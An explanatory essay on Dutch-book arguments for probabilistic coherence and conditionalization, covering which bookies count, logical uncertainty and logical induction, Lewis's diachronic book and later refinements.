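# Which bookies count: Dutch-book arguments, non-Bayesian agents and logical induction

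## Probabilities as prices, and what defines a bookie

In the philosophy of probability, a Dutch-book argument is meant to expose a fault in someone's degrees of belief by showing that another person could take their money. The arguer treats each degree of belief as the price of a bet and looks for a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable at those prices but together lose money however things turn out. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, mentioned the idea in "Truth and Probability", an essay he wrote in 1926 that was published in 1931, after his death. Bruno de Finetti reached it independently in Italy and published it first, in 1930. Philosophers have since used arguments of the same form to defend rules about what a person may believe at one moment and how beliefs may change.

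The origin of the name "Dutch book" is uncertain. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, the philosopher Alan Hájek finds the phrase in print by 1955 as bookmakers' slang for a losing book, and regards the story about canny seventeenth-century Dutch merchants as speculation. He also warns that the word "bookie" can mislead. At the racetrack, the bookie posts the odds and the public bets. In this literature the roles are usually reversed, so the agent whose probabilities are being tested posts prices, and the bookie sees them and chooses the bets.

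### Tickets and prices

A ticket on A is a contract that pays $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. Suppose A is "it will rain at noon tomorrow" and the agent is 80% confident of it. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* values the ticket by its expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Here that is 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $0 = $0.80. So the agent's price for the ticket, in dollars, equals its probability for A. A ticket that pays $10 is worth ten times as much, and the probability is still the price divided by the prize.

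The agent must buy and sell at this one price. If it buys a ticket for $0.80, it gains $0.20 when it rains and loses $0.80 when it does not; if it sells the ticket, the two amounts change sign. Requiring both sides prevents bluffing. An agent that knew it would be the buyer could post $0.60 for a ticket worth $0.80 to it. Gillies illustrates this in *The subjective theory* with a share dealer. If the dealer is told that a customer wants to sell, he will quote a value somewhat below his true estimate, and if he is told that the customer wants to buy, he will quote one somewhat above it. He has to give his real opinion only if he does not know which the customer wants to do. Gillies therefore has the subject name a number before the other party chooses the size and direction of the bet. Real dealers protect themselves by quoting a higher price for selling than for buying, so the single price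 is an idealization.

The assumption that the agent accepts every bet at its own prices is a further idealization. The case for it is that either side of such a bet has an expected gain of zero by the agent's own probabilities. If the agent refused to sell at $0.80, that would suggest it thought the ticket was worth more, in which case $0.80 would not be its price. Ramsey thought the link between belief and betting was ordinary. He wrote that "all our lives we are in a sense betting", for instance when we go to the station on the assumption that a train will run.

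People may also accept or refuse a bet for reasons other than their probabilities. Hájek's example is someone who needs $1 for the bus home and will gamble at poor odds to get it. To exclude such cases, the arguments assume that the agent values each extra dollar equally and that only money is at stake. Gillies adds that the stakes should be small relative to the agent's wealth, but large enough for the agent to think seriously about them.

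An obvious objection is that an agent who sees a Dutch book coming can decline to bet. One response is to stipulate a forced betting situation. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes, the agent has to post prices, and an opponent then dictates the size and direction of each bet. Another response is to treat the bets as dramatizing a fault in how the agent values things, which exists even if no money changes hands. On either reading, the losses have to come from the agent's prices together with the bookie it faces, not from its taste for gambling.

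### A Dutch book with two tickets

Suppose an agent posts a price of $0.70 for a ticket on A and $0.50 for a ticket on not-A. The bookie sells it one of each. The agent spends $1.20 and receives $1.00, because exactly one of the two tickets pays out.

| Agent's purchase | Net result if A is true | Net result if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on A, for $0.70 | +$0.30 | −$0.70 |
| Ticket on not-A, for $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
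| Both | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

If the prices had been $0.40 and $0.50, the bookie would have bought both tickets for $0.90 and collected $1.00. In general, the agent loses the difference between the sum of its two prices and $1, so it avoids a loss only if they sum to exactly $1. Each trade looks fair to the agent on its own. The Dutch book shows that the two prices are inconsistent with each other, but not which one is wrong. The $0.70 may have been well judged, in which case the agent should have priced the other ticket at $0.30, or both prices may need to change.

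An agent is coherent if its probabilities at a given time obey the axioms of probability. No probability is below 0, a tautology has probability 1, and if A and B cannot both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. De Finetti called prices coherent if no Dutch book could be made against them. By the Dutch-book theorem, the two definitions apply to the same agents, at least for suitably restricted bets.

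To make this $0.20 the bookie had only to read two prices and add them up. Whether it would rain was irrelevant.

### A bookie who has seen the result

A coin lies under a cup, and the bookie has peeked at it. The agent prices a ticket on heads at $0.50 and a ticket on tails at $0.50, which is coherent. The bookie buys the winning ticket for $0.50 and collects $1.00, so the agent loses $0.50 whichever side is up. Any price strictly between $0 and $1 would have lost the agent money, and only an agent that already knew which side was up could have posted prices safe from this bookie. The agent loses because the bookie knows more, so the loss is no evidence of bad reasoning.

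Hájek responds to this case by arguing that a bookie who knows the outcomes can profit from the agent in the actual circumstances, but not in the other possible ones. That is correct for any fixed set of bets, since the heads ticket would have lost the bookie $0.50 had the coin landed tails. But the method "peek, then buy the winning ticket" makes money however the coin lands. A definition of a bookie must therefore specify what the choice of bets may depend on, as well as require a profit in every possible case. This is easy to overlook when all the bets happen at once, but it becomes important when betting runs over several days, because the bookie's later bets can then depend on what has happened in between.

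What a bookie "knows" is best understood as the information needed to pick the bets. Hájek observes that the bookie need not be cunning or informed, since someone who sold the two tickets on A and not-A by chance would inflict the same loss of $0.20. It matters only that somebody could pick those bets by examining the agent's prices alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes a defect internal to the agent, which anyone could deduce from its beliefs and valuations, from a loss that takes superior factual knowledge to inflict.

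Every Dutch-book proof therefore needs a rule about who may bet against the agent, even if the rule is unstated. A rule that excludes too many bookies lets badly confused agents avoid losses, while one that admits too many makes every agent lose, so the proof doesn't count against any of them. Hájek compares the second failure to arguing that people should follow a norm because anyone who violates it will eventually die. Everyone who follows it will die too, so death is no reason to follow it. A loss counts against an agent only if some other way of setting prices might have avoided it.

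### Four features of a bookie

The rule can vary in what the bookie knows, how much they can compute, which sets of bets they may combine, and what counts as winning.

A bookie might know only the agent's present prices. It might also know the agent's plan for changing them, the prices the agent will in fact post next week, or the facts that determine whether the tickets pay. The coin example shows that a bookie should not be allowed to know those facts. It is far less clear whether a bookie may know the agent's plans, and much of the dispute over belief change depends on the answer. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock has argued that we should look at what the bookie must know in each case before drawing any conclusion about the agent's rationality.

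Computing power matters because an agent can be ignorant of things that follow from what it already knows. Let A be the statement that a certain 200-digit number is prime. An agent that has not run the test might post a price of $0.10 for A, and a bookie with a faster computer can run the test and trade accordingly. The bookie needs no extra evidence to do this, and the answer could not have been different, so the agent's loss is "sure" in the strictest sense. The classical arguments leave out this kind of uncertainty, called logical uncertainty, by assuming, as Hájek says, an ideally rational agent that is logically omniscient. That is a demanding assumption for any other agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who is not fully confident of Fermat's Last Theorem, perhaps because they have not heard that it was proved, and notes that no procedure can decide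 in general whether a sentence is a logical truth.

The Dutch book against the agent with prices of $0.70 and $0.50 works only if the bookie may sell both tickets and add up the results. This assumes what Hájek calls the package principle, that the value of a collection of bets is the sum of their separate values. A man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but sensibly refuse to take both. Small stakes reduce that worry, but they do not help with infinite collections. In an example from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne that Hájek retells, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat any finite number without penalty, but loses her place in the Garden if she eats infinitely many. Taking every piece is a disaster, even though each further piece is worth taking. De Finetti allowed only finite sets of bets, on the ground that a person only ever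 makes finitely many. A rule for which bookies count must also specify whether the bookie may spread bets over time, and whether there are tickets on the agent's own future prices.

The strictest standard of winning requires a profit in every possible case. Under a weaker one, the bookie must never lose and must gain in at least one case; Hájek calls such a set of bets a semi-Dutch book. Under a much weaker standard, a bookie can win without ever being certain of any profit, provided that the possible losses never exceed a fixed amount while the possible gains grow without limit as trading continues. Under each weaker standard, more bookies count as winners, so more agents are at fault.

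### Conditionalization and the non-Bayesian agent

Coherence concerns prices at a single time. The usual rule for changing them is conditionalization, or Bayesian updating, and it rests on conditional probability. The probability of A given E is

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is above 0.

In betting terms it is the agent's price for a ticket on A with a refund if E turns out false. To conditionalize is to adopt this number as the new probability of A on learning E and nothing stronger:

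P_new(A) = P_old(A | E).

Suppose that on Monday the agent gives a probability of 0.40 to fog on Tuesday, and 0.30 to both fog and a late flight. Its probability for a late flight given fog is then 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. If the agent then learns only that there is fog, and conditionalizes, it asks $0.75 for a ticket that pays $1 if the flight is late.

Another agent with the same Monday prices might see the same fog and post $0.60 for a late flight and $0.40 for a punctual one. These prices add up to $1, and so did Monday's, so the trick with the two tickets gets no grip on either day. A non-Bayesian agent, in the sense used here, is one like this: its beliefs change in ways other than conditionalization, even if they are coherent at every moment. (The word "Bayesian" often has a broader meaning and covers anyone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief. In that sense the second agent is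 a Bayesian too.)

Such an agent need not be careless. It may have glimpsed something in poor light and become more confident without becoming certain of any statement it could conditionalize on, or it may have thought for longer. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey held that an agent can rationally change its beliefs without conditionalizing on something learned for certain, and he called this view radical probabilism.

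### Which bookies count?

Abram Demski defended a version of Jeffrey's view in "Radical Probabilism" (2020). He argued that an agent may change its mind in almost any way without being irrational, then used Dutch-book arguments to show that some constraints still apply, such as that its beliefs must eventually settle down. A reader asked in the comments which bookies count in these proofs. If any computable bookie may bet, meaning any whose strategy a computer program could carry out, the reader suspected that a much larger bookie could work out which non-Bayesian agent it was facing and how to exploit it.

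The question is fair, because a defence of non-Bayesian agents has to exclude some bookies, and readers may suspect that the defender excludes exactly the inconvenient ones. Demski replied with one rule for agents that are uncertain about logic and another for agents that are not.

In the classical argument, which goes back to Ramsey and de Finetti, the bookie knows the agent's prices and all of logic but no further facts, and must profit in every possible case. In David Lewis's argument for conditionalization, the bookie also knows the rule by which the agent will change its beliefs. Jeffrey and Brian Skyrms, in their radical probabilism, drop that assumption and ask what a bookie can still prove from the agent's present beliefs, including its beliefs about its future beliefs. A bookie with more computing power than the agent can beat a non-Bayesian agent, but can often beat an agent that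 conditionalizes too. Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It restricts the bookie to strategies that a computer can carry out in a reasonable time, but no longer requires the bookie to be certain of winning.

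## The classical answer: a bookie who knows logic and wins in every case

If a bookie who knows only logic and the agent's prices can profit in every possible outcome, the profit can't be due to luck or inside information. The agent had everything it needed to find the losing bets itself, so its prices must be at fault.

Ramsey regarded the fault as a kind of inconsistency. Suppose an agent posts $0.30 for a ticket on "the train arrives before noon", $0.40 for a ticket on "it arrives between noon and one" and $0.60 for a ticket on "it arrives before one". The first two tickets together pay $1 in exactly the cases in which the third does, yet the agent values the pair at $0.70 and the third at $0.60. Ramsey wrote of such a person that "his choice would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered". The philosopher Brad Armendt later called the fault divided-mind inconsistency.

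De Finetti's version, which Hájek describes in simplified form, is a game against an opponent called the Dutchman. The agent sets its prices, the Dutchman chooses a finite set of bets at those prices, and the agent receives what the bets pay in the outcome that is best for it. Since the Dutchman can set every stake to zero, the agent can never be sure of more than breaking even. It does worse only if its prices violate the axioms of probability, in which case it loses money even in the best outcome.

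### The theorem and its converse

By the Dutch-book theorem, if an agent's prices violate the axioms, some finite set of bets at those prices loses it money in every case. The proof takes the axioms one at a time. An agent that prices a ticket at −$0.05 will pay someone $0.05 to take it, and the ticket can only cost the agent more later. An agent that prices a ticket on "it will rain or it won't" at $0.95 will sell the bookie a guaranteed dollar for $0.95. If its price were $1.05, it would pay $1.05 for that dollar.

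The argument for additivity uses three tickets. The bookie sells the two narrower tickets for $0.70 to the agent waiting for the train and buys the wider one from the agent for $0.60.

| Train arrives | Agent's gain on "before noon" | Agent's gain on "noon to one" | Agent's gain on "before one", which it sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before noon | +$0.70 | −$0.40 | −$0.40 | −$0.10 |
| Between noon and one | −$0.30 | +$0.60 | −$0.40 | −$0.10 |
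| Later | −$0.30 | −$0.40 | +$0.60 | −$0.10 |

The same trades work for any two statements P and Q that cannot both be true. The agent loses

price(P) + price(Q) − price(P or Q)

in every row. If this number is negative, the bookie reverses all three trades. Only an agent for which it is exactly zero escapes.

This is half of what the argument needs, because it leaves open whether coherent agents are just as vulnerable. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that no Dutch book exists if the prices obey the axioms. When there are finitely many outcomes, each bet has an expected gain of zero by the agent's own probabilities, and so does any finite set of bets. A set that lost money in every outcome would have a negative expected gain, so no such set exists.

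The converse holds only for the bets that Kemeny and Lehman allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they limited the bookie to a finite number of bets, and that an agent who obeys the axioms can still lose to other kinds of book, such as one whose bets are placed at different times.

### Skyrms's cone

Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, derives the same result from the theory of arbitrage, the economist's term for a riskless profit. His market trades a finite number of goods of any kind. Today's prices form a list x, and there are finitely many possible lists y for tomorrow. A portfolio p records how much of each good a trader holds, with a negative number for anything the trader has sold today and must deliver tomorrow. An arbitrage is a portfolio that puts cash in the trader's pocket today and cannot cost anything tomorrow:

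p · x < 0, and p · y ≥ 0 for every possible y.

The dot stands for quantity times price, summed over all the goods.

Suppose that apples cost $1 and oranges $3 today. Tomorrow an orange will certainly cost $1, while an apple will cost either $1 or $2. Oranges are overpriced today whatever happens tomorrow, so the trader sells one orange for delivery tomorrow and spends $2 of the proceeds on two apples.

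| Trader's cash | Today | Tomorrow, if apples cost $1 | Tomorrow, if apples cost $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two apples | −$2 | +$2 | +$4 |
| One orange | +$3 | −$1 | −$1 |
| Total | +$1 | +$1 | +$3 |

The trader did not need to know which prices would occur, or even how likely each was. As Skyrms notes, the argument does not involve probability yet.

An arbitrage exists exactly when today's prices lie outside the convex cone of tomorrow's possible price lists. Economists call this the fundamental theorem of asset pricing. The cone contains every list one can make by multiplying the possible lists by nonnegative numbers and adding the results. In the fruit market, it contains all the prices at which an orange costs at least half as much as an apple and no more than an apple. Today an orange costs three times as much as an apple, so today's prices lie outside the cone and an arbitrage exists.

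If x is in the cone, it is a sum of tomorrow's lists with nonnegative weights. A portfolio worth at least zero at each of those lists is therefore worth at least zero at x, so nobody receives money for taking it on. If x is outside the cone, some flat boundary separates it from the cone. When the price lists are drawn as arrows, an arrow at right angles to that boundary gives the portfolio. In the fruit market, the boundary is the line on which an orange costs twice as much as an apple, and the arrow at right angles to it is "plus two apples, minus one orange".

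The same reasoning applies if we replace the fruit with the three train tickets and assume that by tomorrow everyone will know when the train arrived. If we list the two narrower tickets first and the wider one last, tomorrow's prices can only be (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) or (0, 0, 0). In each list the last number is the sum of the other two, and scaling and adding the lists preserves this. Today's prices, (0.30, 0.40, 0.60), don't add up this way, so they lie outside the cone, and the bookie's three trades are the arbitrage. On this account, beliefs must be additive because truth values are additive.

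The argument also assumes that every statement will eventually turn out true or false. Skyrms calls this a much stronger assumption than any before it in his derivation, and notes that an intuitionist could reject it. Saying that the bookie "wins in every case" requires a list of the cases, which logic supplies in the classical argument.

### Which bets may the bookie offer?

If the bookie reverses its three trades on the train, the agent gains $0.10 no matter when the train arrives. Hájek calls this a Czech Book. A guaranteed gain seems as good a reason to violate the axioms as a guaranteed loss is to obey them, so the two arguments seem to cancel out.

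Hájek's repair has the agent accept bets it considers fair or better than fair, where the usual version includes only the fair ones. A coherent agent can then make certain gains, for example by buying tickets on A and on not-A from someone who sells them for $0.45 each. But it never takes a set of bets that is certain to lose, because every set it accepts has an expected gain of at least zero. An incoherent agent might still do well if everyone around it offered only Czech Books. That is a serious problem if the argument is about making money, but not if it is about inconsistency, since the Czech Book also depends on the agent's valuing the same payoffs at both $0.70 and $0.60.

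Another objection is that an agent's degrees of belief need not equal the prices it considers fair. The agent in the first section, with prices of $0.70 for A and $0.50 for not-A, lost $0.20. Suppose instead that 0.70 and 0.50 are its degrees of belief, and that it uses them to work out which bets are fair. Its expected gain from buying a ticket on A for $0.70 is 0.70 × $0.30 − 0.50 × $0.70 = −$0.14, so it would refuse to buy at that price but would be glad to sell. The price that favors neither side is 0.70 / 1.20, or about $0.58, for A and about $0.42 for not-A. These prices add up to $1, so the bookie gets nothing.

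The philosopher Brian Hedden used the term negation incoherence for agents whose beliefs in a statement and its negation do not sum to 1. In *The Stubborn Non-probabilist*, Wroński and Godziszewski (2017) work out which of these agents escape a Dutch book. They calculate the agent's price for A by dividing its belief in A by the sum of its beliefs in A and not-A. A Dutch book exists exactly when the resulting prices violate the axioms. For example, an agent that gives belief 1/3 to each of three exclusive possibilities and 1/2 to each pair is vulnerable, because its price for each of the three single tickets is $0.40 and the bookie can sell it all three for $1.20. Another of their agents believes a tautology to degree −3 but escapes, because the division turns its beliefs into ordinary probabilities. The Dutch-book theorem still holds, since it concerns prices, but the result undermines the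 inference from an agent's prices to its beliefs. Anyone who makes that inference needs a separate reason to identify the two.

The result also depends on how many bets the bookie may combine. Imagine a lottery over all the whole numbers, in which the agent thinks no number is likelier than any other. Its price for a ticket on each number must be $0, because any positive price, repeated often enough, would add up to more than $1. But its price for a ticket on "some number wins" is $1. These prices violate countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. No finite set of bets can exploit the violation, but a bookie who can make infinitely many bets can sell the agent the ticket on "some number wins" for $1 and take a ticket on every single number for nothing. The agent gets its $1 back from the first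 ticket but must pay the bookie $1 on the winning number, so it loses $1. De Finetti and the statistician L. J. Savage both refused to require countable additivity of rational belief, and cases like this lottery make their refusal attractive.

If the bookie could use any infinite set of bets, it could beat even an agent whose beliefs are entirely sensible, as an example from the philosopher Vann McGee shows. An agent believes a coin is fair and considers an endless series of bets on when Tails will first appear. Bet 1 costs the agent £1 on Heads and pays £3 on Tails. Bet 2 costs £4 if the first toss is Tails, pays £12 if Heads and then Tails come up, and is off otherwise. Bet 3 costs £12 if Bet 2 paid, and pays £32 if Tails first appears on the third toss. The series continues, and each bet has an expected gain of £1. But the agent loses each win on the next bet and ends up £1 poorer however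 the coin falls, even though its beliefs are countably additive.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew concluded from such examples that no Dutch-book argument for countable additivity can work. In *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, Lopez-Wild argues that this conclusion is too hasty. The agent's expected gain after n of McGee's bets is £n, but the whole series is worth −£1, so the expected gain does not approach the value of the whole series as bets are added. Lopez-Wild would allow only "mean-convergent" sets of bets, in which it does. He builds on lecture notes by the statistician David Freedman, who required the running total of gains and losses to stay within a fixed bound. McGee's stakes exceed any bound, and Lopez-Wild notes that even Las Vegas limits bets.

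Freedman's condition supports the conclusion better than Lopez-Wild's own. At the lottery agent's prices, any finite number of the lottery bets has an expected gain of zero, but the complete set is worth −$1, so the book that exploits this agent is not mean-convergent at those prices. Freedman's rule still admits the book because its running total stays between −$1 and zero. The lottery agent can't be exploited with finitely many bets, but it can be with infinitely many bets under a fixed bound. Without a bound, every agent can be exploited.

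### The 87,653rd digit of pi

So far the bookie has needed only the simplest logic, such as the fact that a train cannot arrive both before and after noon. But a bookie with unlimited knowledge of logic knows every theorem. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), which summarizes the theory of logical induction, gives the example of the statement "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". An agent that has not computed the digit, and knows no quick way to guess it, might sensibly post a price of $0.10.

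Anyone who has computed the digit can take that agent's money with certainty. If the digit is a 7, they buy the ticket for $0.10 and collect $1, a profit of $0.90. If it is not, they sell the agent a ticket for $0.10 and never have to pay out, a profit of $0.10. The agent would also have lost money at any other price strictly between $0 and $1.

The bookie who computes the digit has learned something that could not have been otherwise, unlike the bookie who peeked at the coin. The bet this bookie then makes cannot lose in any possible case, so it counts as a Dutch book, and the agent counts as incoherent for not having done a long calculation.

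Garrabrant and colleagues reach the same result from the axioms. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, since a necessary truth follows from anything. A statement can't be less probable than one that implies it, so a coherent agent must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. To pass the classical test, an agent must be logically omniscient, meaning certain of every logical truth.

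Reading the axioms narrowly does not solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes versions that require certainty only about tautologies of propositional logic, about all logical truths, or about all necessary truths. The statement about pi is not a tautology of propositional logic, so the weakest version permits a price of $0.10. But an agent who sets that price obeys the axioms and still faces a certain loss, so the converse theorem fails. The stronger versions restore the theorem by requiring certainty about more truths. The encyclopedia also mentions counting only losses that a bookie could inflict by a mechanical formula, but that does not help here because a digit of pi can be computed mechanically. Even the weakest version is hard for a real agent to satisfy, since a truth table for a statement with 100 independent parts has more than 10^30 rows.

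Posting $0.10 would also be imprudent if the agent knew that the bookie had the answer. By its own estimate, the agent would lose $0.10 with probability 0.9 and $0.90 with probability 0.1, an expected loss of $0.18. If it posted $0 instead, it would lose nothing with probability 0.9 and $1 with probability 0.1, an expected loss of $0.10, so it would do better to post a price it did not believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about such cases, that an extreme price may be the safer bet even though the intermediate one better reflects the evidence.

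The classical rule excludes every price between $0 and $1, so it gives no reason to prefer $0.10 to $0.60. Its defenders can reply that it describes an ideal, but a mathematician who has to decide which conjecture to work on still needs that kind of guidance.

### Good, Hacking and Eells

Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem with this requirement at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1950 proposed weakening the coherence condition so that it could apply to reasoners with limited powers. The problem also troubled Savage, who accepted the classical theory. Someone who had to bet on a remote digit of pi would need to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up Savage's worry in 1967 in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*.

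Hacking proposed to judge the agent by what it knows. The agent must be certain of a logical truth only if it knows that the statement is a logical truth, and its price for "A or B" must equal the sum of its prices for A and B only if it knows that A and B are incompatible. A Dutch book must then give the bookie a profit in every case that the agent has not ruled out, including cases that a longer calculation would show to be impossible. Selling the agent a ticket on "the digit is a 7" for $0.10 is no longer a Dutch book, because for all the agent knows, the bookie will have to pay $1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Pettigrew later suggested a similar restriction.

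Some agents still fail the weaker test. Anyone who knows what a digit is knows that exactly one of the ten tickets from "it is a 0" to "it is a 9" will pay. If the agent posts a price of $0.12 for each, a bookie can sell it all ten for $1.20 without computing anything.

The philosopher of science Ellery Eells returned to the problem in 1990. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, he observed that the classical standard is implausibly strong, since a bookie can exploit an agent by knowing just one logical fact that the agent doesn't. He too wanted a weaker Dutch-book condition, and they say he found flaws in Hacking's solution, though they do not specify the flaws.

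Their own objection is that proposals of this type, which relax the axioms until someone has proved an implication, don't say how to set prices before the proof. Ignorance can even help an agent pass Hacking's test. An agent that has never noticed that A and not-A cannot both be true could price A at $0.70 and not-A at $0.50 and still pass.

An agent that knows its elementary logic can also pass with absurd prices. Suppose it posts $0.91 for "the digit is a 7" and $0.01 for each of the other nine possibilities, and then posts the same prices for every later digit. The prices for each digit add up to $1, and the agent has proved nothing that contradicts them. Garrabrant and colleagues hold that a good reasoner would move towards 10%, because without a quick way to guess the digits it should go by how often such claims turn out true. In the digits that people have computed so far, about one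 in ten is a 7. If that pattern continued, a bookie who kept selling this agent tickets on 7 at $0.91 would make about $0.81 per digit on average. But the bookie could never be certain of winning the next bet, so its profits don't count under the classical rule.

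## The bookie who knows how the agent will change its mind

The classical bookie looks at only one day's prices at a time, so he can't exploit the agent that saw fog and priced a bet on a late flight at $0.60 instead of $0.75. Critics of subjective probability considered this a serious gap. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, quotes the philosopher Henry Kyburg, who complained in 1978 that nothing in the theory required a person to conditionalize on evidence. Hacking had argued in 1967 that no coherence argument for conditionalization was possible.

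Ramsey and de Finetti both endorsed conditionalization, but neither gave a Dutch-book argument for it. De Finetti showed that a bookie can enforce the formula for P(A | E) as the price of a refundable ticket, by assembling the same ticket from ordinary ones. But his result only constrains prices on a single day, so an agent could follow the formula on Monday and still ignore it when updating on Tuesday. David Lewis found the missing argument, which the philosopher Paul Teller published in 1973 with full credit to him. Lewis's own version appeared only in 1999.

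### Lewis's book

Lewis's bookie knows the agent's update rule, which sets the agent's new prices after each thing it might observe. Suppose an agent gives snow tonight a probability of 0.5, and gives the school closing tomorrow a probability of 0.8 if it snows. By morning the agent will know whether it snowed. But if it did, the agent's rule is to price a ticket on closure at $0.60.

This evening the bookie sells the agent a ticket on closure for $0.80, with a refund if it doesn't snow. The bookie also sells the agent a $0.10 ticket that pays $0.20 if it snows. If it snows, the bookie buys back the closure ticket in the morning for $0.60.

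| Agent's trade | Net result if it snows | Net result if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the refundable closure ticket for $0.80 | −$0.80 | $0.00 |
| Buys the snow ticket for $0.10 | +$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Sells the closure ticket for $0.60 | +$0.60 | no trade |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

After a snowy night it makes no difference whether the school closes, because the agent no longer holds the closure ticket. Without the snow ticket, the bookie would gain $0.20 if it snowed and nothing otherwise, so the ticket spreads the profit across both cases. Each trade is fair by the agent's prices at the time of the trade.

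The agent's loss is always the gap between the two prices, multiplied by the probability of the evidence:

|P(A | E) − new price of A| × P(E).

Here that is 0.20 × 0.5 = $0.10. If the rule had set the morning price at $0.90, the bookie would have bought the refundable ticket for $0.80 and sold it back for $0.90. The snow ticket would then have paid $0.10 and cost $0.05, and the bookie would have made a certain profit of $0.05.

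Skyrms traces the loss to a commitment to two prices for the same bet. Anyone who wants to bet on closure given snow can take the refundable ticket tonight at $0.80, or wait and, if it snows, trade an ordinary ticket in the morning at $0.60. In *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* (1993), he stresses that the incoherence lies in the combination of tonight's prices and the rule. Merely holding one opinion today and another tomorrow isn't incoherent, and he thinks critics who looked only at the two sets of prices were understandably sceptical.

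The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a weaker kind of inconsistency than the classical one, in which the agent holds the conflicting valuations at the same time. The snow agent only plans to value closure given snow at $0.60, but that plan is part of how it now manages its beliefs, and it conflicts with what the agent now thinks.

### Why conditionalizing protects the agent

In 1987 Skyrms proved the converse, that a bookie who knows the agent will conditionalize can't use that knowledge to guarantee a profit. Suppose the snow agent's rule were to charge $0.80 for the closure ticket after snow. The bookie could then make any of the morning's trades tonight instead, using a refundable ticket at the same price. A two-day strategy is therefore equivalent to a finite set of bets placed tonight, and if tonight's prices are coherent, no such set loses the agent money in every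 case.

Both results assume that the agent will learn exactly one of several statements that exclude each other and cover every case, such as "it snowed" and "it did not snow". Gallow shows in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that conditionalizing can itself lead to a Dutch book if the possible pieces of evidence overlap. Suppose someone rolls a fair die out of sight and will tell the agent either "it is at most 4" or "it is at least 3", whichever is true, choosing freely if both are. The agent gives "3 or 4" a probability of 1/3 before the announcement, and conditionalizing on either statement raises that to 1/2. So the bookie can buy a ticket on "3 or 4" from the agent for $0.33 before the announcement and sell it back for $0.50 afterwards, whichever statement the agent hears. The agent would have avoided this loss by keeping its price at $0.33.

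The natural fix is to conditionalize on "they told me that it is at most 4", since the agent will hear only one of the two announcements. If the speaker picks at random when both are true, the probability of "3 or 4" then stays at 1/3. But the agent now needs probabilities for how the speaker chooses what to say. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to Lewis the view that an ideal agent's possible evidence never overlaps, and notes that this leaves the rule's status unclear for agents who aren't ideal.

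### Can the agent see it coming?

An agent that knows its own rule can work out the bookie's plan as easily as the bookie can. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher suggested that such an agent would turn down tonight's tickets and lose nothing. Skyrms replied that Lewis's theorem is correct because it concerns an agent that honors the prices it posts. He also examined a version in which the bookie must disclose its strategy and the agent may decline to trade tonight.

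If the agent declines tonight and it snows, the bookie will come back in the morning and offer $0.60 for a closure ticket. The agent will then consider that price fair and sell. By tonight's probabilities, the agent would lose $0.40 on this sale with probability 0.8 and gain $0.60 with probability 0.2, an expected loss of $0.20. Since snow has a probability of 0.5, declining tonight has an expected cost of $0.10, the same as the Dutch book. If the bookie pays the agent a tiny premium on every trade, the agent will prefer the Dutch book, because it involves more trades.

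Levi also questioned whether a rational bookie would return in the morning. Skyrms answered with a bookie who starts with the agent's probabilities and conditionalizes. If it snows, this bookie values the closure ticket at $0.80 and would buy it for $0.60, and so has a reason to return.

The reply works only if the agent can't bind itself tonight to refuse the morning's offer, since an agent that could do so would avoid the loss. But it would want to bind itself only because it already considered its morning price a mistake, and the Dutch book was meant to expose that conflict. Skyrms's argument also replaces a certain loss with an expected one for the agent that declines, since that agent would end up $0.60 richer if it snowed and the school stayed open.

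In *Diachronic Rationality* (1992), Maher held that under suitable conditions it is irrational to carry out a change of belief that violates conditionalization. He did not defend the snow agent's kind of rule, but he also did not accept that agents must always avoid Dutch books. Ulysses, for example, expects the Sirens' song to convince him that sailing towards them is safe. He could make this change agree with conditionalization by deciding beforehand that sailing towards them is safe if he hears the song, but that would be absurd, and Skyrms agreed that rationality doesn't require it. The Dutch book against Ulysses shows a conflict between his present beliefs and a change he foresees, but the sensible response is to have himself tied to the mast.

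### Mistaken evidence and evidence of probability zero

Lewis's theorem assumes that whatever the agent learns is true. Suppose the snow agent mistakes a heavy frost for snow. It has received its refund on the closure ticket and is down $0.10 on the snow ticket. But because it believes that snow fell, it sells the bookie a closure ticket for $0.60. If the school stays open, the agent finishes $0.50 ahead, so the bookie loses money on bets that were supposed to guarantee a profit.

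The bookie can repair the book in this example, because an agent that is certain of snow will give away a ticket that pays only if it did not snow. The bookie takes one that pays $0.60, and the mistaken agent again loses at least $0.10. If the agent might instead overlook snow that did fall, the bookie can take a free ticket on snow in the same way. Michael Rescorla proved a general theorem for agents that may become certain of something false in *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (2022). Pettigrew derives Rescorla's argument as a special case of a broader one in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false* (2020).

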